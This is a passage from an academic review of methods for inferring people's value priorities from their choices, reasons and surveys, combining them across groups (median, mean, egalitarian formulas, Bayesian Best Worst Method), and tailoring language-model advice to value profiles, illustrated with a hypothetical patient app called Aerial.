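Part of this argument is informal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are longer. The one-line proof does not depend on this conjecture. The proof also implies that, whatever an assistant does for the patient, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes the resulting loss at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

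People nevertheless guess each other's wishes and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, and a designer has to supply them because they can't be learned from any amount of observation.

Asking for reasons runs into the same problem, since speaking is also behaviour. A patient who always said the opposite of what she thought would use the same words as an honest patient with opposite values, so reasons help only if one assumes that people broadly mean what they say.

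### Choices with reasons attached

Siebert and colleagues infer that the values behind a choice should appear in the reasons a person gives for it. They assume, following the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, that "valuing is deliberatively consequential". For example, someone who values privacy will treat it as a reason when she decides about matters that affect it. She may still share a photo of her conference talk because she cares more about recognition that day. But if privacy never counts as a reason for her, she probably does not value it.

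They tested the idea on a 2020 public consultation about energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality, with 1,376 participants. Each participant divided 100 points among six policy options, such as "the municipality takes the lead" and "inhabitants do it themselves". Participants could then explain in writing why they gave points to an option, and 876 of them wrote 3,229 explanations.

Four annotators read the explanations and marked the words that pointed to a value. They agreed on a list of 18 values specific to this consultation, like the lists that Axies produces. The researchers kept the five most frequent: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

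To get from points to values, they needed to know which values each option serves. They counted a value as relevant to an option if at least 20 explanations mentioned it there. Every participant starts with this same table of relevant values, and some of the following methods then adjust it to the individual:

| Method | How it ranks a person's values |
|---|---|
| Choices alone | Each value gets the points of every option to which it is relevant |
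| Reasons alone | Each value gets one point for every explanation that mentions it |
| Tie-breaking | Where choices leave two values level, the one she mentioned goes first |
| Reasons over choices | If she mentions a value that her choices rank below an unmentioned one, the unmentioned value no longer counts as relevant to that option |
| Reasons against reasons | If she gives different values as reasons for two options, each value counts only for the option where she mentioned it |
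| Combined | The last three methods in turn, ending with tie-breaking |

### When a choice and a reason disagree

An imaginary participant gives 60 points to "inhabitants do it themselves" and 40 to generating energy on a large scale in a few places. She explains only the first choice, writing that she wants to decide for herself what goes on her roof. The annotators label her reason self-determination.

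All five values are relevant to her first option, but only cost-effectiveness and nature are relevant to her second. Her choices therefore rank these two values highest, although she mentioned neither. Based on the reason she gave, self-determination ranks first and the other four are tied.

| Value | Points from choices | Points after putting reasons over choices |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 40 |
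| Nature and landscape | 100 | 40 |
| Leadership | 60 | 60 |
| Cooperation | 60 | 60 |
| Self-determination | 60 | 60 |

Under the method, cost and nature do not count as reasons she chose the first option, so they lose that option's 60 points. Tie-breaking then ranks self-determination above leadership and cooperation because it is the only one of the three she mentioned.

The top of this ranking is plausible, but the rest is odd. Leadership, which in this consultation meant that somebody takes charge, now ranks above cost and nature. She never asked for anyone to take charge, and her reason suggests that she would rather nobody did. Leadership keeps its 60 points because 40 of the participants' explanations connected it with the same option, and because it did not start ahead of self-determination. The method therefore counts her not mentioning cost as evidence against cost, but does not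 do the same for leadership.

### Checking the rankings against human judgement

Two evaluators who knew the consultation read participants' choices and explanations, then judged which of two values mattered more to each participant. They did not see the calculated rankings. They made 1,047 comparisons and answered "I do not know" in 281 of them. Both gave a judgement on 269 comparisons but agreed on only 122, or 45%. Their kappa score was 0.247, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

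*Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, the extended account from 2024, reports that on the comparisons where the evaluators agreed, the combined method matched their judgement 2.64 times as often as choices alone. Siebert and colleagues had originally reported 3.31 times. Their first table of relevant values linked cooperation to large-scale generation, although only 17 explanations made that link and the threshold was 20. The later table corrects this error, which may explain part of the difference between the two figures.

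Choices alone were a weak baseline because cost-effectiveness was relevant to all six options, so it always received all 100 points and ranked first, or joint first, for every participant. This method could not distinguish people who wanted cheap energy from people who wanted an unspoilt view, so it would often disagree with a human reader. The researchers also picked pairs of values on which their methods disagreed, which makes the differences between the methods look larger than they would in a random sample.

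Reasons alone did nearly as well as the combined method, so the choices added little. The evaluators had read those same reasons, which probably favoured methods that rely on them. The organisers could have run a better test by asking a few hundred participants to complete the Best Worst Method and comparing the results with the estimated rankings.

### Asking the people whose answers conflict

A participant's choices and reasons may conflict because someone labelled her explanation wrongly, because she connects an option with different values than most people do, or because she fails to act on what she values. The researchers therefore propose that the system ask her. In the original design, it might ask whether privacy is more important to her than social recognition. In the 2024 version, it asks whether it has identified the values in her explanation correctly.

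Not everyone has time for such questions, so the system first approaches the people whose two rankings differ most. It calculates the distance between the rankings by checking each pair of values, adding 2 if their order is reversed and 1 if they are tied in only one ranking. With five values, the maximum distance is 20. The woman with the roof scores 10, and participants averaged 8.0.

The researchers tested this with software based on RobBERT, a Dutch language model, that labels explanations automatically. It first learned from the explanations of a tenth of the participants. In each round, the system selected 39 more people and used the annotators' existing labels in place of their answers, without actually questioning anyone.

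Selecting people by conflict had no clear advantage. The labels and rankings improved about as quickly when the system picked people at random or picked the explanations the software was least certain about. One reason is that people who had written little tended to have the largest distances, because most of their values tied at zero mentions. The system therefore kept selecting the people whose explanations were least informative. The experiment did not establish whether real participants would correct the labels, change their choices or ignore the question.

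Labelling errors also affected the rankings. Even when trained on all the available data, the software reached an F1 score of only 0.64, on a scale from 0 to 1 that reflects both how many of its labels were correct and how many of the correct labels it found. The resulting rankings differed from those based on the annotators' labels by an average distance of 1.88, slightly less than one reversed pair. The standard deviation was 2.88, so many rankings must have been nearly right and some badly wrong. Rankings for new participants would probably be less accurate, because the software was trained on the same explanations it labelled here.

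### Predicting judgements from past comments

Other researchers check their estimates by predicting what a person will say next, so they don't need evaluators. In *Towards Characterizing Subjectivity of Individuals through Modeling Value Conflicts and Trade-offs*, Lee and Goldwasser (2025) collected 18,669 judgements by the eight most active commenters on a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong.

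Their system, SOLAR, uses a language model to identify which values conflict in each story and which value the commenter preferred. For a new story, it finds five of the commenter's past comments on similar value conflicts. If the story is about a wedding quarrel, these might include comments about money or family duty as well as other weddings. The language model GPT-4o then uses the five comments to predict whether the commenter will find the behaviour acceptable.

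The table shows macro F1 scores out of 100, which average the F1 scores for "acceptable" and "unacceptable". A story counted as controversial if less than 70% of the forum's users agreed on the verdict.

| What GPT-4o received | All stories | Controversial stories |
|---|---|---|
| Comments by random other people | 72.17 | 52.65 |
| Random comments by the same person | 74.99 | 55.40 |
| Her comments on similar stories | 76.78 | 55.66 |
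| The same, including stories she judged differently | 77.43 | 57.45 |
| Her comments matched by Schwartz's ten values | 75.81 | 55.00 |
| Her comments matched by value conflicts (SOLAR) | 78.06 | 60.63 |

With comments by random strangers, the score was already 72, presumably because most people judge most quarrels alike and the language model can predict those judgments. SOLAR's lead over the next best method on all stories is only 0.63 points, which chance could easily produce with about 5,600 test cases. Its lead is clearer on controversial stories, where knowing the individual should matter most. But even there, a much smaller model that had learned each commenter's verdicts without analysing values scored 59.95.

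Schwartz's ten values worked less well than using comments on similar stories. Lee and Goldwasser suspect the values are too abstract for everyday quarrels. Their own categories, 111 clusters of values that the language model had named, show how the commenters differed. One put respect for boundaries above social expectations in 90% of the stories where the two conflicted, and another did so in 45%. Nobody asked the commenters whether these figures matched their own sense of their priorities. Each commenter had left at least 1,782 usable judgements, far more than Aerial would ever have from a patient.

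A correct prediction does not show that the system has found the right values. If Aerial correctly predicts that its patient will stay at home again, that choice is equally consistent with the patient valuing autonomy, procrastinating or holding a mistaken belief about doctors.

### Predicting survey answers

Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, studied many more people with less information about each. They converted the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, trust and politics, into short statements. For each of 800 respondents, a language model read up to 200 statements the person had agreed with, then predicted that person's answers to 39 other questions.

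| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o without information about the person | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o with facts such as age and income only | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o with 200 of her statements | 63.5% |
| The most common answer among all respondents | 65.0% |
| The most common answer among respondents most like her | 73.7% |
| A small language model trained on the survey | 74.7% |

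GPT-4o was given 200 of each respondent's statements, but it did slightly worse than a simple method that ignored them and always gave the majority's answer. GPT-4o's task was harder in one respect, because it had to work out what the majority thinks, while the simple method could look this up. Ten models from 2024, including GPT-4o, all scored between about 55% and 65%. Newer models may do better.

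The comparison with similar respondents needs no language model, but it used answers from about 92,000 other people. With only 1,600, its accuracy fell to 70.4%. Aerial's designers could try it if many patients had answered the same questions. They would have to assume that a patient who agrees with a group on most questions also agrees with it on the next one.

### What people leave unsaid

Researchers have also estimated values from ordinary writing. *Whose Values?* (2025) describes a project that built value profiles of 19,000 Reddit users from 11.4 million comments. The more two users' profiles differed, the more they tended to disagree.

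*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) compared such estimates with the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Twenty people chatted with an AI companion for a month, and a language model then predicted their answers to the questionnaire's 57 portraits. The predictions agreed moderately with their actual answers. The model overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition, and participants objected when it gave too much weight to passing remarks. If patients' chats produced the same bias, Aerial would overestimate how much its users want autonomy. Thirteen of the 20 participants still left convinced that AI can understand human values, so users may not notice when such an estimate is wrong.

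A person may fail to mention a value because she does not care about it, because it seems too obvious, or because the subject never came up. Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Value Faces*, had a language model rate Schwartz's values in people's chat messages. In early tests, the model gave low ratings to values that nobody had discussed, so they added a "no data" rating for values with no evidence yet. The method for the energy consultation has no such category, which is why cost fell so far in the estimated priorities of the woman who wrote only about her roof.

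Koo and colleagues made a separate profile for each of a person's relationships. Among 18 participants, these profiles doubled the odds of correctly identifying which chat a conversation came from. With four equally likely chats, that would raise the chance of a correct identification from 25% to 40%. Differences between the profiles also matched differences participants had reported beforehand. A patient's messages to her daughter could therefore suggest different priorities from her messages to her doctor, as one would expect if the other person influences which subjects come up.

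In the energy consultation, 500 of the 1,376 participants gave no reasons for any of their choices. For them, the system could use only the choices, which put cost-effectiveness first for everyone.

### Reasons that come after the choice

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that moral judgements come from intuition rather than reasoning, which would mean that many of the reasons people give come after the judgement. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* sets this objection aside because its aim is to support public participation, not to model how people make moral decisions. This reply is fair for a consultation, where a council can reasonably take citizens at their word, but less convincing for an app like Aerial.

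Letting people label their own reasons can reduce errors of interpretation. Participants in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) select and rank the values behind each of their answers, so software doesn't have to infer them from the text, though a language model still assigns each chosen label to one of Schwartz's ten values. Designers could suggest reasons to people who struggle to put their own into words. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), a language model lists reasons that different people might have for preferring each of two options. But someone who had no reason for a choice can also pick a respectable one from such a list.

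How people are asked about their values can affect their answers. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions affects how people assess their values. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that talking with a language model temporarily shifts people's stated priorities towards personal interests, meaning openness to change and self-enhancement. The comparison group read AI-written considerations but could not reply. An app that discusses a patient's reasons with her might therefore change the priorities it is meant to measure.

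Follow-up questions about labels would not expose an invented reason, but changing the options would reveal more. Suppose the patient says she stays at home so that others can have the appointment, but she is actually afraid of bad news. The app labels her reason "available care", and she confirms it when asked. If the app then tells her that the surgery has plenty of free appointments today and she still declines, available care was probably not her reason for staying at home.

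## Whose ranking should count, and how can rankings be combined?

Five neighbours share a camera at the entrance to their building. They have to agree on weights for the software that decides which recordings to keep. Three of them give privacy a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and the other two give privacy 0.1 and safety 0.9.

If the five neighbours take the mean, privacy gets 0.46 and safety 0.54, so safety comes first although most of them put privacy first. If they take the median, which is the middle answer when all five are in order, privacy gets 0.7 and the majority's weights apply to everyone. They could also choose the privacy weight that makes the largest disagreement as small as possible, which is 0.4 because it is 0.3 away from each group's weight.

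The mean differs from the median because the mean reflects how strongly people feel. The two neighbours who prefer safety consider it nine times as important as privacy, while the other three consider privacy only 2.3 times as important as safety. Reflecting this difference is a good reason to use the mean if all five use 0.9 to express the same strength of preference. If they don't, people who like extreme numbers get more influence than people who avoid them.

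### One formula for all three results

Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, treat the three results as special cases of one method. Let $x_{ij}$ be the weight or rank that person i gives to value j, $c_j$ the group's weight or rank for that value, and $s_i$ the person's influence, which is normally the same for everyone. The method chooses the group's numbers so that this distance is as small as possible:

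$$U_p = \Big[\sum_i \sum_j s_i \, |x_{ij} - c_j|^p\Big]^{1/p}$$

The parameter p determines how much large disagreements count. If p is 1, the formula simply adds up all the disagreements, and the median gives the smallest total. If p is 2, it squares them first, which leads to the mean. The higher p is, the more the largest disagreements dominate, and at infinity only the single largest one counts. Here are the results for the neighbours:

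| p | Privacy | Safety | Sum of the five disagreements about privacy | Largest disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 1.44 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 1.47 | 0.33 |
| Infinity | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.30 |

Safety overtakes privacy when p is about 1.6.

Lera-Leri and colleagues call the result for p = 1 utilitarian and the result for p = ∞ egalitarian, which they link to Rawls's concern for the worst-off. These labels are too generous, because the formula measures only how far apart people's opinions are, while utilitarians want to maximise well-being and Rawls was concerned with people who have the least. The neighbour who disagrees most with the group might be barely affected by the camera, for example if they use the back door and never pass it.

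The results also differ in how easily people can manipulate them. If one of the two safety-minded neighbours claims that privacy deserves no weight, the egalitarian result falls from 0.40 to 0.35 and the mean from 0.46 to 0.44. The median stays at 0.70, so she gains nothing by exaggerating.

### Residents and countries

Lera-Leri and colleagues tried the method on 795 participants in the energy consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân, using the value rankings that Siebert and colleagues' combined method had estimated. With p = 1, cost-effectiveness and nature tied for first, and the other three values tied behind them. For every p they tested from 2 to 10, cost-effectiveness came first and nature second, with the other three still tied. With p = ∞, all five values tied.

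One would expect the egalitarian result to be a tie in any large and varied group. If one person ranks a value first and another ranks it fifth, third place minimises the largest disagreement, whatever everyone else thinks. The method reduced the largest disagreement by a third compared with p = 1, but the municipality would have learned nothing about its residents' priorities from the tie.

The researchers also combined participants' views on which values each policy option serves. With p = 2, the result is the share of participants who connected a value with an option. The highest share was 45.2%, for leadership and the option in which the municipality takes the lead. Since no share reached a majority, no option served any value with p = 1, and every option served every value to the degree 0.5 with p = ∞. In both cases all six options look the same, so a ranking of values cannot help anyone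 choose between them.

The second test used survey data from 34 European countries. The weight of "religiosity" in a country was the share of people who called religion important in their lives, and the rest of the weight went to "permissiveness". This is crude, since a person can be both devout and permissive, but Lera-Leri and colleagues intended it only as a simplified illustration. The table shows the combined weight of religiosity:

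| p | All countries have equal influence | Influence depends on population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| Infinity | 0.580 | 0.580 |

With p = 2 and each country's influence proportional to its population, the result estimates the share of all people in these countries who call religion important, which is just under half. If all countries have equal influence, so that Georgia counts as much as Germany, the result is just over half. The order of the two values therefore depends on whether one counts people or countries. It also depends on p, because when influence is proportional to population, religiosity moves into first place between p = 2 and p = 3.

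At infinity, population does not affect the result. The result of 0.58 is halfway between Georgia (0.94) and Czechia (0.22), and the other 32 countries could have given any answers between those two without changing the result.

### Choosing the parameter

Lera-Leri and colleagues advise decision-makers to plot how far the result for each p is from the two extremes. The halfway point was near p = 3 for the energy consultation and between 2 and 3 for the countries, so the same p can give a result closer to the majority in one group and closer to the outliers in another. The plot helps people understand the options but gives no reason to prefer one. Because people could also use it to pick the p that produces the answer they wanted, the neighbours should agree on a rule before they reveal their weights.

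In *Finding Our Moral Values*, Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025) recommend choosing p to suit the situation. They recommend p = 1 when a city holds a well-attended and representative vote on its budget, and p = ∞ when a minority has far more at stake than everyone else, as when a city replaces stairs with ramps. They recommend a value in between when wealthy residents are more likely to take part than poor ones.

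The last two recommendations don't distinguish people with unusual opinions from people who are disadvantaged. Suppose most residents give accessibility a weight of 0.1 and wheelchair users give it 0.7. The egalitarian result is 0.4. If one resident then gives accessibility no weight, the result falls to 0.35, so the formula protects him as much as it protects the wheelchair users. A higher p also doesn't help poor residents with moderate views. The city could help them more directly by increasing their influence, $s_i$, until it matches their share of the population.

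### When the combined answers do not fit together

The neighbours' medians add up to 1 because there are only two values. With three values this can fail. Suppose three patients who use Aerial give these weights:

| | Well-being | Autonomy | Available care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Patient B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Patient C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The median for each value is 0.3, so the three medians add up to 0.9 instead of 1. Rescaling fixes this easily, but majority votes on pairs of values produce a worse problem. Two of the three patients put well-being above autonomy, two put autonomy above available care, and two put available care above well-being. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each patient ranks the values in a clear order.

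*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) treats such cases as part of a general problem. When issues are connected, a group's judgments on them need to fit together, but combining people's views one issue at a time does not guarantee that they will. Means avoid both difficulties here because they always add up to 1 and always give an order or a tie.

People may also mean different things by the same value. *Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) gives the example of two people who both put security first, one of whom wants strict gun control while the other wants guns for self-defence. If one rates gun control as +1 for security and the other rates it as −1, the mean is 0. The combined result then puts security first but is neutral about gun control, a position neither person holds. Abia and colleagues suggest splitting such a value in two, for example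 into personal and public security, before anyone ranks the values.

They also propose the principle of minimal decision divergence, under which a group should choose the weights that lead to decisions differing least from those its members would have made with their own weights. Suppose the camera can either delete a recording at once, which scores 1 for privacy and 0 for safety, or keep it for a month, which scores 0 for privacy and 1 for safety. Three neighbours would delete it and two would keep it. The mean weights lead to keeping it, which overrules three people, while the median weights lead to deleting it, which overrules two. The principle therefore favours the median here, though it ignores how much each person minds being overruled.

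### The Bayesian Best Worst Method

The Best Worst Method (BWM) is also hard to use with groups. People choose different best and worst criteria, so they compare different pairs and their answers cannot be averaged directly. Most researchers calculate each person's weights, then take the mean. In *Bayesian best-worst method*, Mohammadi and Rezaei (2019) object that the mean is sensitive to outliers and does not show how much people differ. They propose a statistical model that estimates the individual and group weights together.

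The model uses the same comparisons as ordinary BWM but treats them as evidence about the weights, much as draws from a bag are evidence about its contents. If a patient rates well-being 8, autonomy 5 and available care 1 relative to the least important value, the model treats this as 14 draws, 8 of them for well-being. It treats her comparisons with the most important value similarly, except that larger numbers there indicate smaller weights. Larger numbers therefore count as more evidence, although someone who answers 9 need not be any surer than someone who answers 3.

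The model then assumes that everyone's weights scatter around one set of group weights. In symbols, person k's weights follow a Dirichlet distribution, which is a standard distribution for positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$w^k \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\gamma \, w^{agg})$$

Here $w^{agg}$ is the set of group weights, and γ (gamma) measures how closely individuals' weights cluster around it. The software cannot solve the model exactly, so it generates thousands of sets of group weights that are plausible given everyone's answers.

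Mohammadi and Rezaei also use these sets to produce what they call a credal ranking. For each pair of criteria, the software calculates the share of plausible sets in which one has a higher group weight than the other. They tested the method on 50 students' answers from Rezaei's original study of mobile phones. Technical features had an average group weight of 0.205 and basic requirements 0.193, and the confidence that technical features mattered more was 0.71. An ordinary ranking would have put technical features first without showing how uncertain this was.

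The 71% figure is the probability that the group weight for technical features exceeds the other group weight, where a group weight is the centre around which individuals' weights scatter. It is not the share of students who cared more about technical features. Readers could easily confuse the two, because Mohammadi and Rezaei describe the confidence as the extent to which the group prefers one criterion to another.

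The difference matters most in a divided group. If there were 500 neighbours instead of five, split in the same proportions, safety would still rank first at the centre. With so many people, the credal ranking would show a confidence close to 1 that safety outweighs privacy, although 300 of the 500 put privacy first. A low γ would indicate that people differ widely, but not whether they form two camps or are spread out evenly. Since the model estimates every individual's weights, analysts could also report the share of people who put each value first.

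The model probably does not solve the problem of outliers either. None of the model's six average weights for the students differed from the ordinary mean by more than about 0.015. Mohammadi and Rezaei take this closeness as a sign that their model is valid, but it is weak evidence if the mean is unreliable. They leave the role of outliers to future research.

### Reporting groups separately

It is simpler to say that three of the neighbours give privacy 0.7 and two give it 0.1. With hundreds of people, software has to find the groups. *Unified Bayesian Frameworks for Multi-criteria Decision-making Problems* (Mohammadi, 2022) extends the Bayesian model from one centre to several. The extended model estimates the weights at each centre and the probability that a given person belongs to each group, but the analyst has to choose the number of groups.

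The grouping method can change who ends up in which group. *Unveiling and unraveling aggregation and dispersion fallacies in group MCDM* (2023) compared two ways of grouping people who had judged airline baggage handling. Only one treated weights as shares of a whole, and around 50 participants changed groups depending on which method was used.

In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) let the number of groups depend on how far people are willing to compromise. Each person has a limit on how much the group's weights and interpretations may differ from her own. The software links people whose views are close enough, gradually moves their views towards each other, and breaks a link if the views turn out to be too far apart. The people who remain connected share one set of weights.

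The researchers applied this to 876 participants in the energy consultation. Nobody had asked the participants how far they would compromise, so the researchers tried four limits based on the distances between participants. The strictest limit produced 45 groups, many with a single member, and the others produced eight, three and one. The researchers preferred the version with eight groups, which showed a disagreement that a single consensus would have hidden. Turning the municipality into a major energy supplier was the best option for one group and the worst for another.

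They found that several agreements represented people better than one did. But adding groups nearly always improves representation, and 876 groups of one would represent everyone perfectly. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* therefore measures both how well each group's value system fits its members and how distinct the groups are. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also assigns each person to one of several value systems. It assumes that people nearly agree on what the values mean and differ mainly in how important they find them, which would not hold for the two people who disagree about guns.

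Separate groups are most useful when a system can treat them differently. Aerial could let each patient choose between a cautious setting and an independent one. The neighbours share one camera, so they still need a joint decision, but the separate figures at least show who would be worse off under it.

### Acceptance and acceptability

All these methods start from what people think. In their study of smart meters, van de Kaa and colleagues use a distinction between social acceptance and ethical acceptability drawn by one of them, the philosopher Behnam Taebi. Social acceptance means that a technology is "accepted or merely tolerated by a community", while ethical acceptability is judged by moral reflection on the issues it raises.

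People can accept a technology that is ethically unacceptable or reject one that is acceptable. For example, households might accept a meter that sells their data because nobody told them about the sales, or reject a harmless one because of a false rumour. Taebi argues that surveys of acceptance miss some ethical issues and philosophical analyses often lack the views of the people affected, so each kind of research could fill a gap in the other.

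Van de Kaa and colleagues mention two ways to connect acceptability with what people actually accept. One is to define acceptability as what people would accept if they reasoned under ideal conditions. The other, which they chose, is to include ethically important values in the study even if the people affected do not mention them. This puts a value on the list, but the respondents still decide how much it counts. For example, distributive justice came last on the household list because experts guessed that households would care little about it. If it was included because fairness matters morally, that guess is no reason to neglect it.

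A survey of patients' priorities shows what Aerial should do only if Aerial ought to do what most patients prefer. Another survey could not establish that assumption, because it would show only how many people believe that apps should follow surveys. If the residents of a town gave no weight to the privacy of an unpopular minority, hardly anyone would think this settled whether that privacy should be protected.

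Priorities can still be part of a moral argument, but whose priorities count depends on why they are being used. If the reason is to respect a patient's right to run her own life, Aerial should use her own weights for decisions that affect only her, and there is nothing to aggregate. If patients' priorities matter because they are evidence of what makes lives go well, well-informed patients' answers should count for more. If they matter because everyone should have an equal say in shared decisions, the people waiting for appointments need a say too.

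### Fair procedures, discussion and rights

One reply to the gap is that people will never agree on the correct ranking, so they should look for a fair way to decide. Lera-Leri and colleagues start from this idea, which they take from the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who follows Rawls in holding that reasonable people have conflicting beliefs about values. The neighbours, for example, might never agree about privacy but still accept the result of a vote.

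But people can disagree about procedures as well. Researchers on collective choice look for rules that meet certain conditions of fairness. For example, the group should adopt any view all its members share, it should not matter who gave which answer, and no one person should always get her way. The median, the mean and the egalitarian result all meet these conditions in the neighbours' case, so the conditions rule out bad procedures but do not select one, and somebody still has to argue for the choice. That argument may be easier to settle than the one about privacy, especially if nobody yet knows which rule would favour them.

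Another reply is that people should discuss their values before they rank them. Abia Alonso and colleagues say that discussion can bring out hidden arguments and help people agree on what they are talking about, even if they still disagree on the answer. That would help with the two meanings of security. But discussion can also lead to groupthink or push people further apart, and it takes time and is hard to organise for a whole city. Abia Alonso and colleagues mention the anonymous rounds of the Delphi method as a compromise.

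Priorities that people still hold after a good discussion are closer to what they would accept under ideal conditions, so they are better evidence of acceptability than quick questionnaire answers. Organisers could partly test how much better by randomly dividing similar people into several groups and comparing the groups' weights after discussion. If the groups reached very different conclusions, the results would depend more on who happened to speak up than on the quality of the arguments.

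The third reply is to accept rankings but limit what they may decide. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as trumps that individuals hold against decisions that would benefit the community as a whole. In a decision rule, such a right works as a constraint. If tenants have a right not to be filmed inside their homes, the neighbours may not point the camera at a window, however much weight they give to safety.

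A right protects people more reliably than an egalitarian formula, which moves the group's weights towards whoever has the most extreme opinion. A right protects a wheelchair user who needs a ramp even if she gives accessibility an average weight or never fills in the questionnaire. But rights can conflict, and their limits are often unclear. For example, one patient's claim to be seen today may delay another's emergency appointment. Courts and parliaments decide such cases, so protecting people through rights also depends on procedures, though these are harder to change than an app's settings.

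### People who were affected but not asked

Even a perfect method of combining rankings can use only the answers people give. Abia and colleagues discuss participatory budgets, in which residents propose and vote on ways to spend public money. In Paris, one of the most successful examples, 137,622 people took part in 2023, or about 6.5% of residents. Some studies suggest participants tend to be wealthier than other residents, though Abia and colleagues say more research is needed.

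Serramia and others adjust the result of a budget vote by combining the votes with a value system representing the whole society. The resulting budget largely satisfied both voters and non-voters. This is promising, but someone still has to find out what the non-voters value, and people who ignore a vote may ignore a survey too.

A consensus can also leave out people who answered. The consensus of Lera-Leri and colleagues excludes 42% of the participants in the energy consultation. These people may have been busy or uncomfortable with writing, and nothing suggests that they had the same priorities as everyone else.

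For Aerial, the people most likely to be missing are those who never use it. If only its users set the weights, they decide how much it matters that other patients can get an appointment. Suppose users give available care a weight of 0.07, and an equal number of people in the waiting room would give it 0.40. Including both groups would raise the mean weight to 0.235. The designers could also give more influence to people with more at stake, but they would have to decide whether a patient who can't breathe has more at stake than one who can't get an appointment.

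Some of the people affected cannot answer, such as patients with advanced dementia or people who will develop COPD in ten years. Somebody has to speak for them, as the smart-meter experts did for the public, and may get their priorities wrong. Designers can at least record which answers are guesses and check whether different guesses would change the app's advice.

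## What happens when value questionnaires are applied to language models?

Researchers use value questionnaires with language models in two ways. Some give a model a person's value profile so that its advice or actions suit that person. The questionnaire then measures a person, as usual, but the model may not act on the result. Others have the model answer the questions itself to find out its own priorities, though it is doubtful whether its answers measure anything.

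### Advice that fits a person's profile

Suppose Aerial had a chat function and a patient asked it whether she should move in with her daughter. Her independence, her safety and her daughter's welfare are all at stake, and no reply can favour them all. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, had models answer questions like this for people with known priorities. In a sample of real chatbot conversations, a quarter of the requests for personal advice contained a value conflict.

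The profiles came from 959 Americans who completed the 57-item Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). The researchers centred the scores and picked 152 profiles that differed from one another as much as possible. A language model wrote 1,501 requests for advice, and a model rated how relevant each of Schwartz's 19 narrower values was to each request (0, 0.5 or 1). The system multiplied each rating by the person's centred score for that value and selected the two values with the highest products. The system then prompted for advice that followed those two values and played down up to two relevant values that the person had rated below their own average.

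Suppose the patient's centred scores are 0.9 for independent action, 1.0 for caring and 0.4 for personal security, and the relevance ratings are 1, 0.5 and 1. The products are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, so the prompt leaves out security. This result depends on her average score, which sets the zero point. If the questionnaire had contained a few more portraits that she found unlike her, her average would have been lower and her centred scores higher. If all three were 0.3 higher, the products would be 1.2, 0.65 and 0.7, and security would replace caring in the prompt.

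GPT-4o-mini then rated how strongly each reply expressed each value. The table shows the average rank correlation between these ratings and the person's profile, counting only the values relevant to the request.

| What the model received | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Only the request | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| The person's age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Her full profile of 19 values | 0.29 | 0.21 |
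| The selected values | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| The selected values, with activation steering | 0.48 | – |
| The selected values, with extra training | 0.52 | – |

Activation steering shifts the model's internal numbers in a direction associated with a value as the model writes. The extra training adds a small component for each value, which makes replies that express that value more likely. Both methods require access to the model's internals, so the researchers could not try them on Gemini.

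Surprisingly, two well-chosen values worked better than all 19. But these scores came from another language model, GPT-4o-mini, and people noticed a much smaller difference between personalised and ordinary replies. When 51 participants rated replies on a six-point scale, the selected values averaged 4.62 in the personalised replies and 4.44 in the ordinary ones. The only personalised replies they rated came from prompting with the selected values, so the evidence for larger gains from steering and training depends on GPT-4o-mini's judgement. The people behind the 152 profiles did not say whether the advice suited them, and it may not have, since a reply could mention the patient's independence more often and still tell her to move.

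Personalisation worked least well for people who cared most about power, achievement and wealth. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the models lean towards caring and cautious advice by default, and that this tendency is harder to overcome for these users. They also warn that tailoring a reply to someone's values probably makes it more persuasive, regardless of who is using it to persuade.

### Ranking actions with ValuePilot

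Luo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ValuePilot*, used people's value priorities to rank actions rather than to word advice. They chose six values: curiosity, energy, security, happiness, intimacy and fairness. GPT-4 wrote household scenarios, each with a list of possible actions, and scored each action from −1 (strongly against a value) to 1 (strongly for it). After a second check by GPT-4 and a review by four people, 11,938 scenarios remained. They then trained a smaller network on these scenarios to score actions in new ones.

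The user rates each value from 0 to 1, and the system stretches the ratings away from the middle. Ratings of 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.88 and 0.12, so the first value counts about seven times as much as the second instead of 2.3 times. Luo and colleagues argue that people choose moderate numbers even when they have strong preferences. But someone who used 0.7 and 0.3 to express a mild preference would get a ranking based on a strong preference.

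To rank the actions, the system uses PROMETHEE, an established method from operations research that compares options in pairs. If two actions have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$ on a value, the preference for the first is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

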